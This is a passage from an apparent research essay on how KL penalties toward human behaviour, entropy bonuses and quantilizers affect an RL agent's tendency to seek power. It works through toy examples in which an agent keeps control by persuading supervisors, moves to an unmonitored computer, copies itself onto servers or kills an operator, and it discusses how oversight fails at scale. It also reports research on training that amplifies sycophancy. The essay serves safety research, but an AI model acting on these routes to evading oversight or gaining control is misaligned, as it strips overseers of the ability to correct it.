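β log [ (1 − p) exp( V/β ) + p exp( Q′/β ) ]

This is higher than V only if Q′ is higher than V. A copy of a state's only action therefore adds nothing, whereas it would add value under an entropy bonus. A new action that the reference never takes also adds nothing, however good it is.

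When there are rewards, some option-seeking remains under the penalty, because the agent can shift its choices toward rewarded options. The soft value lies between the reference's average return and the best return it could get, and moves toward the average as β grows. In the second version of the handover example, people who kept control would get an average reward of 0.3, since they take the rewarded continuation 10% of the time. At β = 1, the soft value of keeping control is log(0.1 e³ + 0.9), or 1.07, so the agent would prefer keeping control to a certain reward of 1. The entropy bonus values the same position at 3.30. Of this, 2.08 comes from having choices and would be there even if no continuation were rewarded, and the penalty removes that part.

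### Two changes, not one

Replacing an entropy bonus with a penalty toward human behavior changes two things at once. It removes the reward for having more actions, and it replaces uniform weights with human ones. The normalized uniform penalty makes only the first change. To isolate the second, we can imagine an agent that incurs the human-anchored penalty but also receives log|A| at each step, where |A| is the number of available actions. We include this hypothetical agent only for comparison. The table gives the probability of keeping control in the handover example with every coefficient set to 1.

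| Version | log\|A\| paid at each step? | Uniform weights | Human weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards zero | Yes | 0.889 | 0.296 |
| All rewards zero | No | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| One continuation pays 3 | Yes | 0.964 | 0.550 |
| One continuation pays 3 | No | 0.772 | 0.133 |

Removing the bonus for having more actions available divides the odds of keeping control by 8 in every case, because keeping control leads to eight actions and handing it back leads to one. Switching to human weights divides the odds by 19 when all rewards are zero, because people hand control back 19 times for every time they keep it. When one of the eight actions is rewarded, the switch divides the odds by 22, because people also choose that action slightly less often than chance.

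Only the factor of 8 comes from a change in the incentive to seek options. The factor of 19 comes from an assumption about people that was made up for this example. If people instead kept control 95% of the time, the agent under the human-anchored penalty would keep it 95% of the time with no reward and 98% of the time with one, more often than under the entropy bonus. So the case for human weights depends on how people behave in the situations that matter, but the case for removing the entropy bonus's incentive to seek options does not.

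One general advantage of human weights is that duplicate actions make no difference. The normalized uniform penalty gives later options no value in themselves, but its reference still depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer replaced the hand-back button with eight identical ones, the uniform reference would keep control only one time in nine, and so would the agent when all rewards are zero. With eight identical buttons for keeping control and one for handing it back, both would keep control eight times in nine. A human-imitation policy splits the same 95% or 5% among the copies, so the total for each choice stays the same.

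### The entropy bonus inside the penalty

The human-anchored penalty still contains an entropy bonus. Expanding the logarithm in the divergence gives

−β KL(π || π₀) = β Σ π(a) log π₀(a) + β H(π)

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, interpret the first term as a reward for actions that are likely under the reference policy. The two terms cancel exactly when the agent copies the reference policy, and otherwise the first outweighs the second. In the example with eight continuations, the human policy has an entropy of 2.08, almost the maximum, but an agent that copies it loses the same 2.08 through the first term.

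The cancellation requires the entropy and log-probability terms to have equal coefficients, and designers sometimes change them. Adding an ordinary entropy bonus with α = 1 to the human-anchored penalty with β = 1 gives the entropy term a coefficient of 2 and leaves the log-probability term at 1. When all rewards are zero, the agent then keeps control 39% of the time instead of 5%. An engineer who adds the bonus to encourage exploration therefore brings back some of the option-seeking that the penalty had removed.

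Wang and colleagues recommend separate coefficients for practical reasons. They took simulated robots that could already run or hop and trained them further with an additional reward, such as one for moving sideways. In the sideways task, a four-legged robot trained with separate coefficients reached a total reward of 5,568, versus 4,019 with the ordinary KL penalty, though results varied widely between episodes and runs. In all three tasks, they gave the log-probability term the larger coefficient. With a finite list of actions, this discourages option-seeking, because a state where the reference spreads its choices is then worth less than zero. An agent trained this way on a human reference would be drawn to situations in which people's behavior is predictable.

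### When the constant matters

Brown and colleagues describe the entropy bonus as a KL penalty whose reference gives every action a weight of 1, so the weights add up to |A| instead of 1. Dividing the weights by |A| to make them add up to 1 would add log|A| to the penalty at each step, which doesn't affect behavior if every path has the same number of steps and every state has the same number of actions.

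The constant matters when the agent can change the number of actions, as in the handover example, or the number of steps, as in SimpleChain, the task on which Yu and colleagues saw SAC avoid finishing. In SimpleChain, under a penalty toward the uniform distribution over the same range of actions, acting at random would earn no bonus. Every further step would lose 0.05, so the agent would have a reason to finish.

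Yu and colleagues' remedy, SACZero, subtracts the average entropy, but states with more actions still have an advantage. The normalized uniform penalty also removes that advantage, because it subtracts the maximum entropy of the agent's current state.

A KL penalty also avoids the problems that entropy has with continuous actions. The divergence is never negative, and changing the units doesn't affect it, because the agent's probability density and the reference's change by the same factor. The penalty can still make stopping attractive during training. A policy that already departs from its reference is penalized at every step, so until further training corrects the departure, it can reduce its total penalty by stopping sooner.

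### What the reference rules out

As long as β is above zero, the agent will never take a path that the reference never takes, whatever the reward, because doing so would make the divergence infinite. This is the strongest guarantee the KL penalty offers, but it seldom applies to a language model, which gives every possible next token some probability, so even very unlikely behavior remains possible.

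The path distribution gives the exact change in probability for paths that are unlikely but not impossible. A path's probability is multiplied by exp( (R − V)/β ), where V is the soft value at the start. In the handover example, keeping control and taking the rewarded continuation becomes 18.3 times as likely, rising from 0.5% to 9.2%, and all other paths become slightly less likely. For a set of paths, such as all those on which the agent gains power, the factor is the average of exp( R/β ) over the set divided by its average over all the reference's paths. The agent therefore seeks power more often than people do only if this average is higher for the paths on which people seek power than for people's paths overall.

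This is a reduction compared with Turner and colleagues' reward maximizers, which always choose the more powerful position if it has any advantage, however small. But the reduction shrinks as the reward grows. If the rewarded continuation were worth 10 instead of 3, the agent would take it 99% of the time, although people take it once in 200 tries. Human-typical ways of gaining power can become more frequent in the same way whenever they increase reward.

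### The quantilizer's cap

A quantilizer does have a fixed limit, and the proof is short. Let w(x) be the share of plan x's reference probability that falls within the best fraction q. It is 1 for plans clearly inside, 0 for plans clearly outside, and in between for plans on the boundary. The quantilizer chooses x with probability

P(x) = P₀(x) w(x) / q

Since w(x) is never more than 1, P(x) is at most P₀(x)/q. Adding this up over all the plans that lead to an event shows that the event's probability is at most 1/q times its probability under the reference. If each plan has a nonnegative cost, weighting the sum by cost gives MIRI's limit on expected cost.

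At q = 0.1, the quantilizer in the handover example first includes the paying plan, which has a reference probability of 0.005. It fills the remaining 0.095 with plans that pay nothing, all of which tie. If it breaks the ties in proportion to the reference, plans that keep control make up 0.045/0.995 of this remainder, or 0.0043. Dividing by q gives

P(keep control) = (0.005 + 0.0043) / 0.1 = 0.093

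The cap is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. The quantilizer would reach it if every way of keeping control ranked above handing control back. When all rewards are zero, every plan ties, and the quantilizer keeps control 5% of the time, as people do. It uses only the ranking of the plans, so the 0.093 would be the same whether the rewarded continuation had a reward of 10 or 10,000.

The cap is also the best response when the utility function leaves out some cost and we know only that the reference's expected cost is at most 1, as *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the plan whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is k, the agent's expected cost is k. Keeping the worst case at or below 1/q therefore means making no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. Within that limit, an agent gets the most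 utility by raising the probabilities of the best plans by the full factor until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to assume that human behavior, the reference, causes little harm that the specified goal omits. People who specify a goal may forget many possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption seems reasonable for strange disasters but less so for harms that people regularly cause and tolerate in one another, which may include the ordinary pursuit of influence.

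MIRI argues that an agent seeking only a good enough result could get one by building an unrestrained maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would, because building a maximizer is itself a plan, and the cap applies to it. MIRI also reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the agent has many chances to use its extra factor of 1/q.

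### From the penalty to the cap

The KL penalty and the quantilizer are two ends of one family. The Rényi divergence of order ρ between a policy P and a reference P₀ is

D_ρ(P || P₀) = (1/(ρ − 1)) log E_P[ (P(x)/P₀(x))^(ρ−1) ]

As ρ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio P(x)/P₀(x). As ρ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (jessicata, 2016) considers an agent that maximizes its expected score minus a coefficient times this divergence. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score at order 1, a quantilizer at infinite order, and something between the two at intermediate orders.

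The order of the divergence determines how well a limit on it keeps rare actions rare. Suppose people would do something once in a million tries, and the agent's divergence from them is at most log 10, or 2.3. At infinite order, the agent can do it at most once in 100,000 tries. At order 2, the limit is about 0.3% of tries. At order 1, it is about 20%, because the order-1 divergence is an average, which can stay small even when one very unlikely action becomes common. As jessicata points out, only the infinite order stops a policy from making some action much more likely than the reference does.

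With an infinite-order penalty, however, the agent chooses q itself, weighing the average score of the best fraction q against the coefficient times log(1/q). In the second version of the handover example, a coefficient above about 0.56 makes the agent set q at 1 and imitate people exactly. Below that, it sets q at 0.005 and always takes the highest-scoring continuation. It never chooses a value in between, such as 0.1. A designer who wants the cap has to impose it as a limit, because a penalty with the same mathematical form can let the agent jump from one extreme to the other.

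The cap can also stop a system from doing tasks it is capable of. jessicata describes a program that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. Its imitation of a human solver usually fails, so a quantilizer based on that imitation usually fails too, unless q is very small. With a finite order, the program can solve the puzzle, but nothing ensures that it does so in a human way. The same tradeoff arises wherever a system is more capable than its model of people, and the cap restricts the system most in those cases.

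### Penalties applied only as a loss

The analysis of the KL penalty's soft value assumes that the agent counts future penalties when it chooses an action. In language-model training, whether it does so depends on the implementation. The divergence over a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, and an early token affects which tokens come later. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a penalty on the whole sequence penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens that follow, whereas a token-level loss penalizes it only for its own. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found token-level losses in several open-source projects and show that these losses give at best part of the correct gradient.

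Leaving a human-anchored penalty out of the value makes the handover agent more likely to keep control, whereas leaving out an entropy bonus made it less likely. Once the agent has control, it takes the rewarded continuation 69% of the time at β = 1, for an expected reward of 2.07. The penalty for departing this far from people's choices is 1.00, which reduces the value of keeping control to 1.07. If the penalty is only a loss, the agent ignores this later penalty when it decides whether to keep control, and values control at the full 2.07. It then keeps control 29% of the time instead of 13%. With the normalized uniform penalty, the same change raises the probability of keeping control from 77% to 90%. This matches the result for an entropy bonus used only as a loss, since the constant log|A| affects only the value of future states.

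Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, classify the main algorithms by this choice. PPO typically subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason, adds it as a separate loss. They also show that the choice can be harmless when the whole response counts as a single action, because there are then no later steps for the separate loss to ignore. In that case, a loss equal to half the squared log-ratio gives the same expected gradient as a penalty in the reward, provided that the samples come from the current model.

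GRPO uses a different formula, which Liu and colleagues show is only an approximation. The correct penalty discourages an action in proportion to log(π/π₀), and GRPO's does so in proportion to 1 − π₀/π. For an action that the agent takes 1,000 times as often as the reference, the first is 6.9 and the second is just under 1. GRPO's penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the correct one, on the actions that people take least often.

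Tang and Munos trace this to the order of the two policies in the divergence. GRPO's formula has the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ || π), which mainly penalizes an agent for giving too little probability to actions people take. Combined with a reward, it leads to a different policy, in which each action's probability is β π₀(a)/(λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying this rule at both steps of the handover example, with β still at 1, makes the agent keep control 57% of the time. Tang and Munos also describe a simpler mistake, using the log-ratio itself as a loss. Its expected gradient is zero, so it adds noise to training but no penalty.

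In their experiments, the difference between the correct and reversed penalties depended on how far the model moved. When they trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, the two penalties led to similar rewards at the same divergence from the reference. When they trained the small model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, which started far from it, the reversed penalty did little to reduce the intended divergence, and versions that counted later tokens reduced it fastest. The handover example resembles the second case, because people follow the rewarded plan only once in 200 tries.

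## The case that the penalty moves option-seeking toward human-typical routes

A human-anchored penalty doesn't reward an agent for having more choices, but the agent can still gain by taking control wherever people in control would go on to earn more reward. The argument that the penalty redirects power-seeking starts from this remaining incentive and uses the same equations as the argument that the penalty reduces power-seeking. If the penalty on each method depends on how often people use it, and the value of control depends on how skillfully people would use it, training should favor the methods people already use to get their way.

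### The odds of gaining control

Let C be the set of paths on which the agent gains or keeps control. By the reweighting rule from the previous section, the probability of C under the KL penalty is

P(C) = P₀(C) · E_ref[ exp( R/β ) | C ] / E_ref[ exp( R/β ) ]

where the vertical bar restricts the average to paths in C. The paths without control follow the same rule, and dividing one equation by the other cancels the shared average:

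P(C) / P(not C) = [ P₀(C) / P₀(not C) ] · E_ref[ exp( R/β ) | C ] / E_ref[ exp( R/β ) | not C ]

The agent's odds of taking control are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that compares the rewards the reference policy would go on to earn with control and without it. The exponential gives extra weight to the reference policy's best results. But the value of control still depends on what the reference policy would do with it, not on the best return anyone could get from it, which is the basis of Turner and colleagues' measure of power.

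The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, in which prior odds times a likelihood ratio give posterior odds. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show that the trained model is the posterior when the reference policy is the prior and exp( r/β ) is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. An agent trained to make money thus acts roughly like someone drawn from the reference population about whom we know only that they did well financially. Such a person is more likely than average to have run a business or committed fraud, and very unlikely to have used a method that people don't use.

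### Two ways of keeping control

Suppose the agent in the handover example now has two ways to keep control. One is familiar to people, such as persuading supervisors to extend its mandate, and the other is unfamiliar, such as moving to a computer that nobody monitors. The reference takes each route 2.5% of the time and still hands control back the other 95% of the time. Each route leads to eight continuations, one of which has a reward of 3. The reference picks the rewarded continuation 60% of the time after the familiar route, because people know what to do next, but 0.1% of the time after the unfamiliar one.

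At β = 1, the average of exp(R) is 0.6 e³ + 0.4, or 12.45, after the familiar route. It is 0.001 e³ + 0.999, or 1.02, after the unfamiliar one, and 1 after a handover. Weighting the three averages by their reference probabilities gives a total of 1.287, so

P(familiar) = 0.025 × 12.45 / 1.287 = 24.2%
P(unfamiliar) = 0.025 × 1.02 / 1.287 = 2.0%

Control rises from 5% to about 26% in total, and the familiar route accounts for the whole increase. The unfamiliar route is worth a little more than a handover, but it becomes slightly rarer than under the reference because the familiar route gains so much.

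With an entropy bonus, each route counts as 27.1 paths and the handover as one, so the agent takes each route about 49% of the time. An agent trained on reward alone would never hand control back and would have no reason to prefer one route to the other. The agent trained with the KL penalty keeps control less often than either of these agents, and when it does keep control, its choice of route is more like a human's.

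| β (or α) | Familiar route, KL penalty | Unfamiliar route, KL penalty | Control in total, KL penalty | Control in total, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 9.7% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 24.2% | 2.0% | 26.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 0.5% | 86.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

As the penalty weakens, the reduction in control nearly disappears while the redirection grows. At β = 0.3, the agent takes the familiar route 574 times as often as the unfamiliar one. Since only the ratio of reward to β matters, the last row also describes an agent with β = 1 and a reward of 10.

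A large enough reward can still outweigh an unfamiliar method's low probability under the reference policy. At β = 1, the two routes become equally likely if the unfamiliar one's reward is about 9.3 and the familiar one's is still 3.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's own choices decide whether it earns the reward. Familiar routes to influence usually depend on other people, who may refuse. If the 60% reflects a supervisor's decision that the agent can't affect, the familiar route is worth its average reward of 1.8, instead of log 12.45, or 2.52. The agent then takes the familiar route 13% of the time and the unfamiliar one 2.3%. The shift is in the same direction but much smaller.

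### Money, status, persuasion and deference

The argument also applies outside the example. People often seek money, status and allies, and they have left detailed records of what they did with them. A model trained to predict human writing should therefore give a fair probability both to seeking such things and to using them well, though how much of this a particular model has learned has to be measured. Few people have tried to gain influence by taking over a data center, so a human-imitation policy gives that step little probability and, after taking it, would seldom continue in a useful way. The odds formula multiplies these two disadvantages.

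An agent that imitates people also picks up some of their restraint. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* traces much of human ambition to a drive for other people's approval. This drive leads people to seek credit and status and avoid blame, but also to follow social norms, take pride in doing so when nobody is watching, and shun those who break them. A good imitation of people would reproduce both tendencies. Training then favors whichever is associated with more reward, so the restraint survives only if it doesn't reduce the agent's reward much.

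Deference can reduce an agent's control or increase it. People mostly do what those in charge ask, so the human-imitation policy in the handover example usually gives control back. But people also defer to win trust, which can bring them wider responsibilities. An agent that returns a small decision today and receives a larger one next month may be on a path to control without ever doing anything unusual for a person in its position. Counting handovers would make this agent look safe. Anchoring an agent to human behavior also doesn't make it less competitive where people compete. Agents for the board game Diplomacy that play in a human style still try to take territory.

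There is direct evidence that training can amplify flattery, a familiar way of winning favor. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models: a behavior becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(R/β) is higher for answers that show it than for answers that don't. They study agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

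Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. They trace the effect to the people who rate answers, since optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create one.

Shapira and colleagues don't describe flattery as power-seeking, and a chatbot gains no lasting control from a single agreeable answer. But their formula for the size of the change bears on which routes grow, because the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's frequency under the reference. A behavior that people almost never show therefore tends to change little in absolute terms. They also find the same exception as in the two-route example, that rare answers with extremely high rewards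 can reverse the direction of the effect.

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that limits how often a behavior occurs but does not preserve the mix of forms it takes. They derive the smallest correction that stops amplification, which subtracts β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages from the reward whenever the behavior occurs. In the two-route example, it subtracts 1.91 from the reward on every path that keeps control. Control then returns to 5%, but the familiar route accounts for 4.6 percentage points and the unfamiliar one for 0.4, whereas the reference split them evenly. The correction also requires a reliable detector, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect one may exploit its errors. Agreement is already hard to detect when an answer only implies it, and detecting an attempt to gain influence would require telling an honest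 proposal from a manipulative one that uses the same words.

### Rare steps that make ordinary behavior pay

The argument is weakest where one rare step makes ordinary behavior much more effective. *The murderous shortcut* gives a toy example. An agent has to place N toy bricks in a row while a clumsy human operator stands nearby. At each step, it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it instead presses a button that kills the operator and then places a normal brick. If it places a wobbly brick while the operator is alive, the operator knocks the tower over.

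Among runs in which the tower gets built, each additional brick roughly doubles the odds that the run includes killing the operator, because each step succeeds half the time with the operator dead and a quarter of the time with the operator alive. At 75 bricks, those odds are better than 99 to 1. In a second version, wobbly bricks are harmless, so killing the operator makes no later step easier, and the killing remains unlikely until the tower has around 10²⁰ bricks.

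Keeping only successful runs corresponds to a KL penalty with β close to zero and a reward for success alone. A larger β gives some protection, because the odds of any behavior can rise by a factor of at most exp((highest reward − lowest reward)/β). If rewards range from 0 to 3 and β = 1, this factor is about 20. Over 75 steps, the reference policy's chance of a killing is about 7.5 in 10¹⁹, so the agent's is at most about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. Once the reward range reaches about 42β, this limit no longer rules out a killing in half of all runs.

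*The murderous shortcut* gives copying oneself onto 1,000 servers as a more realistic step of this kind, though it treats its model as more interesting than alarming because the model leaves out so much. The copying is unfamiliar, but each copy can then do work that people do every day, and the reference can continue from there. So an agent's first step toward power need not be human-typical if the later steps are.

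### Resampling until something interesting happens

Quantilizers have a related weakness. Turner, first author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, has remarked that a quantilizer's reference distribution has to be safe both to sample from and given that the plan does anything interesting, because users could, and probably would, resample the agent until they got something interesting.

In the two-route example with q = 0.1, the quantilizer earns the reward in 15% of runs and keeps control in 18%, well below the cap of 50%. In most runs, it hands control back and achieves nothing else. A user who wants the reward will rerun the agent until it earns the reward, which takes about seven runs on average. Every rewarded plan involves keeping control, so the user ends up with an agent that has kept control, however strict the cap on each run. As long as all the interesting plans fall within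 the best fraction q, the value of q affects only how long this takes, because those plans keep the same relative shares as under the reference.

The outcome is much better when people can succeed without power. In the earlier example, people complete a task honestly 199 times for every time they do it by seizing resources, so resampling until the task is complete raises the chance of seizure to only 0.5%. Turner's condition is easy to meet for tasks that people do routinely, but hard to meet for tasks that people accomplish mainly by first gaining influence, such as changing how an industry works. A KL penalty with a large enough reward has the same difficulty.

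A designer might try to fix this by choosing better people to imitate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to describe how a good person would do the task, then drawing several answers and returning the highest-scoring one. It points out that the model might describe someone who wrongly believes they are good, which would still satisfy the prompt. The selection would then favor such a person whenever having fewer scruples raised the score.

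### The reply from existing safeguards

Even so, one can still prefer the penalty because, if an agent is going to seek some power, it is better for it to use the routes that laws, auditors and rivals already watch. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defenses against both misuse and misalignment lie outside the model. Email filters, browser protections and staff training, developed over decades against human attackers, also work against phishing messages written by AI. Financial controls and safety regulations add further layers. Narayanan and Kapoor make no claim about KL penalties, but their argument should apply best to agents whose methods resemble people's.

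*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that organizations have long coordinated imperfect people by limiting each role's permissions, keeping audit trails, and making sure that nobody can both start and approve an important action. These measures can carry over to AI agents. They will apply to an agent that asks for a larger budget, but may not apply to one that exploits a flaw in the accounting software to get one.

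The two-route example supports this reply on both counts. At β = 1, the agent takes the unfamiliar route, where safeguards are likely to be limited, 2% of the time with the penalty, compared with 49% under the entropy bonus. Whenever β and α are equal, the odds of keeping control are also more than 120 times lower with the penalty than with the bonus. The second advantage again depends on a reference policy that usually hands control back.

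Safeguards can also discourage attempts if they operate during training. If supervisors blocked half of the successes on the familiar route, the reference's success rate would fall from 60% to 30%, and the agent would take that route 15% of the time instead of 24%. Its use of the unfamiliar route would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%. Safeguards added only after deployment would stop some attempts but would not make the agent less inclined to try.

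The penalty may help most where the law is weakest. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI with all the world's financial data and laws and the goal "maximum profit legally." Schneier expects it to find new exploits, including some that nobody would notice because they are beyond human comprehension. A policy that imitates people would seldom find such exploits, so an agent that the penalty keeps close to that policy would tend to use loopholes that tax lawyers already know and regulators can at least recognize.

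### Speed, scale and copies

The reply assumes that familiar methods stay about as manageable as they are when people use them. But a KL penalty applies to how an agent chooses in each situation and doesn't limit how many agents a developer runs or how quickly they act. Suppose 1,000 people each face the two-route decision once a day, and an office can investigate 50 cases of retained control a day. On average, 25 people take each route, and the office can investigate them all. With 1,000 agents at β = 1, there are about 242 familiar cases and 20 unfamiliar ones, and the office can investigate about one in five. With a million agents, it can investigate about one in 5,000, and there are 20,000 cases a day of the unfamiliar route, which the penalty had made rarer.

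Safeguards designed for people can therefore fail even when every agent does only what a person might do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists speed and replication among the failures that are new with AI. A fault can spread faster than anyone can intervene, oversight that depends on people raising concerns becomes overwhelmed, and the same flaw can appear in every instance built from one specification. Copying also weakens the separation of duties. If one copy starts a transaction and another approves it, they share the same habits and may make the same excuses, so requiring a second signature adds little protection.

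Acts that are harmless on their own can also do harm in large numbers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of financial markets, where large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around rules written to stop human manipulators. Kolt describes potentially billions of agents rapidly making small decisions that are each benign but destructive together. If a person might well have made each decision, the penalty on each is small, and rules about individual conduct may not apply.

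Enforcement has further gaps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that no technical legal infrastructure yet assigns liability among agents and the people behind them in real time and at the scale agents operate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that institutions have limited capacity to monitor agents, and that some laws cover only large developers, which may leave out capable agents from smaller companies.

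Kolt also gives the counterargument that law has dealt for centuries, with mixed results, with corporations and governments, which have abilities no single person has. This makes the problem less novel but is only modestly reassuring. A corporation's power comes almost entirely from human-typical routes such as hiring, lobbying and buying competitors, which are familiar but haven't always been easy to control. A corporation also depends on employees who may refuse an order or report it, while copies of one agent may do neither.

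Part of the problem of scale comes from how developers define an episode. If the reference predicted a person's whole working day, including the pace, sending 10,000 messages in an hour would be extremely unlikely under it, and the penalty would be large. But in RLHF, the reference usually predicts the next token of a single response, so an agent that sends 10,000 ordinary messages, each from a separate run, gets no larger a penalty per message than an agent that sends one.

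## Whether the power-seeking theorems hold when the reference policy is not uniform

In the examples so far, whether a human-anchored agent keeps control depends on the reward, on β and on what people do. The power-seeking theorems are more general. They predict that, for most goals and under a wide range of decision rules, an agent will favor whatever leaves more outcomes within reach. The broadest of these theorems covers the entropy bonus in simple cases, but its proof fails for a KL penalty toward human behavior. If the theorems did cover that penalty, the reductions in the handover example might just reflect the numbers chosen for that example.

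### Counting goals in Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduces its theorem with an example from Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he survives if he goes right and can then get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that always takes the best outcome survives in the other four, where one of the fruits is best.

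The proof works by swapping utilities. If the agent prefers to die, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each ordering that favors death therefore produces two that favor survival, and no two orderings that favor death produce the same one.

A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some fixed permutation of the utilities turns every case where A is more likely into one where B is more likely. If n permutations do this and never produce the same utility function twice, then among all rearrangements of any utility function, those that make B more likely outnumber those that make A more likely by at least n to 1, not counting ties. In this sense, the rule favors B for "most" permutations. In Pac-Man, n is 2.

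### The rules the theorem covers

The result can hold even if the agent doesn't maximize utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that B contains n rearranged copies of A. Even an agent that minimizes utility survives in four of the six orders. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favors survival in two orders and is indifferent in the other four. Its behavior still meets the definition of "most" because it never favors death.

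The theorem also covers Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a temperature. An entropy bonus produces this rule, with α as the temperature, when exactly one path leads to each outcome. In that case, the bonus favors keeping options open for most rearrangements of any reward, and also when there is no reward. The guarantee can fail if some outcomes have more paths than others. With 20 ways to die and α = 5, death would be more likely than survival in all six orders.

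Turner and Tadepalli's appendix proves the result for quantilizers only when the reference distribution is uniform over the options. The proof needs the cutoff for the best fraction q to stay the same when two outcomes are swapped, and it does because both have the same reference probability. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result also holds when the reference gives every option in the larger set at least as much probability as any option in the smaller one. A reference based on people who usually hand control back would instead give more probability to options in the smaller set, so even the conjecture would not cover a quantilizer that uses it.

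### Why a human reference escapes the proof

A KL penalty with a non-uniform reference breaks the same step. When each outcome has one path and its result is certain, the agent chooses outcome x with a probability proportional to π₀(x) exp( u(x)/β ). This is Boltzmann choice with the utility

u(x) + β log π₀(x)

Permuting the utilities moves u(x) to another outcome but leaves β log π₀(x) where it was. The agent's choice therefore depends on each outcome's identity as well as its utility.

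Suppose the reference policy dies 90% of the time and gets each fruit 5% of the time. People don't play Pac-Man like this, but death here stands for shutdown or handing control back. This gives death an advantage of β log 18 over each fruit, which is 14.5 at β = 5, 5.8 at β = 2 and 2.9 at β = 1. The table gives the agent's chance of survival. Each utility for death covers two of the six orders, since swapping the two fruits doesn't change that chance.

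| | β = 5 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death has utility 10 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Death has utility 5 | 14.6% | 40.5% | 89.2% |
| Death has utility 0 | 36.0% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Orders in which survival is likelier | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The same count with a uniform reference | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

At β = 5, the advantage exceeds the whole range of utilities, so no rearrangement makes survival more likely. At β = 2, it outweighs a difference of 5 but not one of 10. At β = 1, it outweighs neither, and the count is the same as for an agent without a penalty. Anchoring can therefore remove the tendency the theorem describes, and weakening the penalty restores it.

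The handover example shows the same change. The reward of 3 could be on any of the nine plans, which gives nine cases. With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the agent is more likely to keep control than to give it up in eight of them. With the human-anchored penalty, this is true in none of the cases at β = 1 and in eight at β = 0.5.

Since only the ratio of utility to β matters, no fixed β removes the tendency for every utility function. But if the range of utilities is less than β log 9, or about 2.2β, death stays more likely than survival under every rearrangement of the utilities. This is because the odds of survival under the reference policy are 1 to 9, and the limit from the brick-tower example lets the agent multiply them by at most exp(range/β). Longer tasks often have a wider range of total reward, so the same β may give less protection there.

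A quantilizer with this reference policy goes through the same three stages as q falls. When q is above 0.2, survival is not more likely in any of the six orders. It is more likely in two of them when q is between 0.1 and 0.2, and in four when q is below 0.1.

Counting orders also misses smaller changes. At β = 5, death is more likely than survival in all six orders, but the agent's average chance of survival is 18%, compared with 10% under the reference policy. As in the handover example, a different reference policy can reverse the effect. If the agent dies only 10% of the time under the reference policy, survival is more likely than death in all six orders at β = 5.

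### Uniform outcomes and uniform actions

A reference policy can be uniform over actions, as in the normalized uniform penalty, without being uniform over outcomes. Pac-Man first chooses between left and right, so under this reference he dies half the time and gets each of the two fruits a quarter of the time. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, survival is more likely than death in four of the six ways to assign them, whatever the value of β. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0 and β = 5, survival is more likely in only two of the six, compared with four under an entropy bonus with α = 5.

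The theorem therefore does not cover the normalized uniform penalty in general. This fits the earlier result that the penalty doesn't reward having more actions. Whichever outcomes people prefer, the counting argument can fail to apply to an agent simply because its reference policy doesn't give more weight to a choice that leads to more outcomes.

### The cost of being hard to retarget

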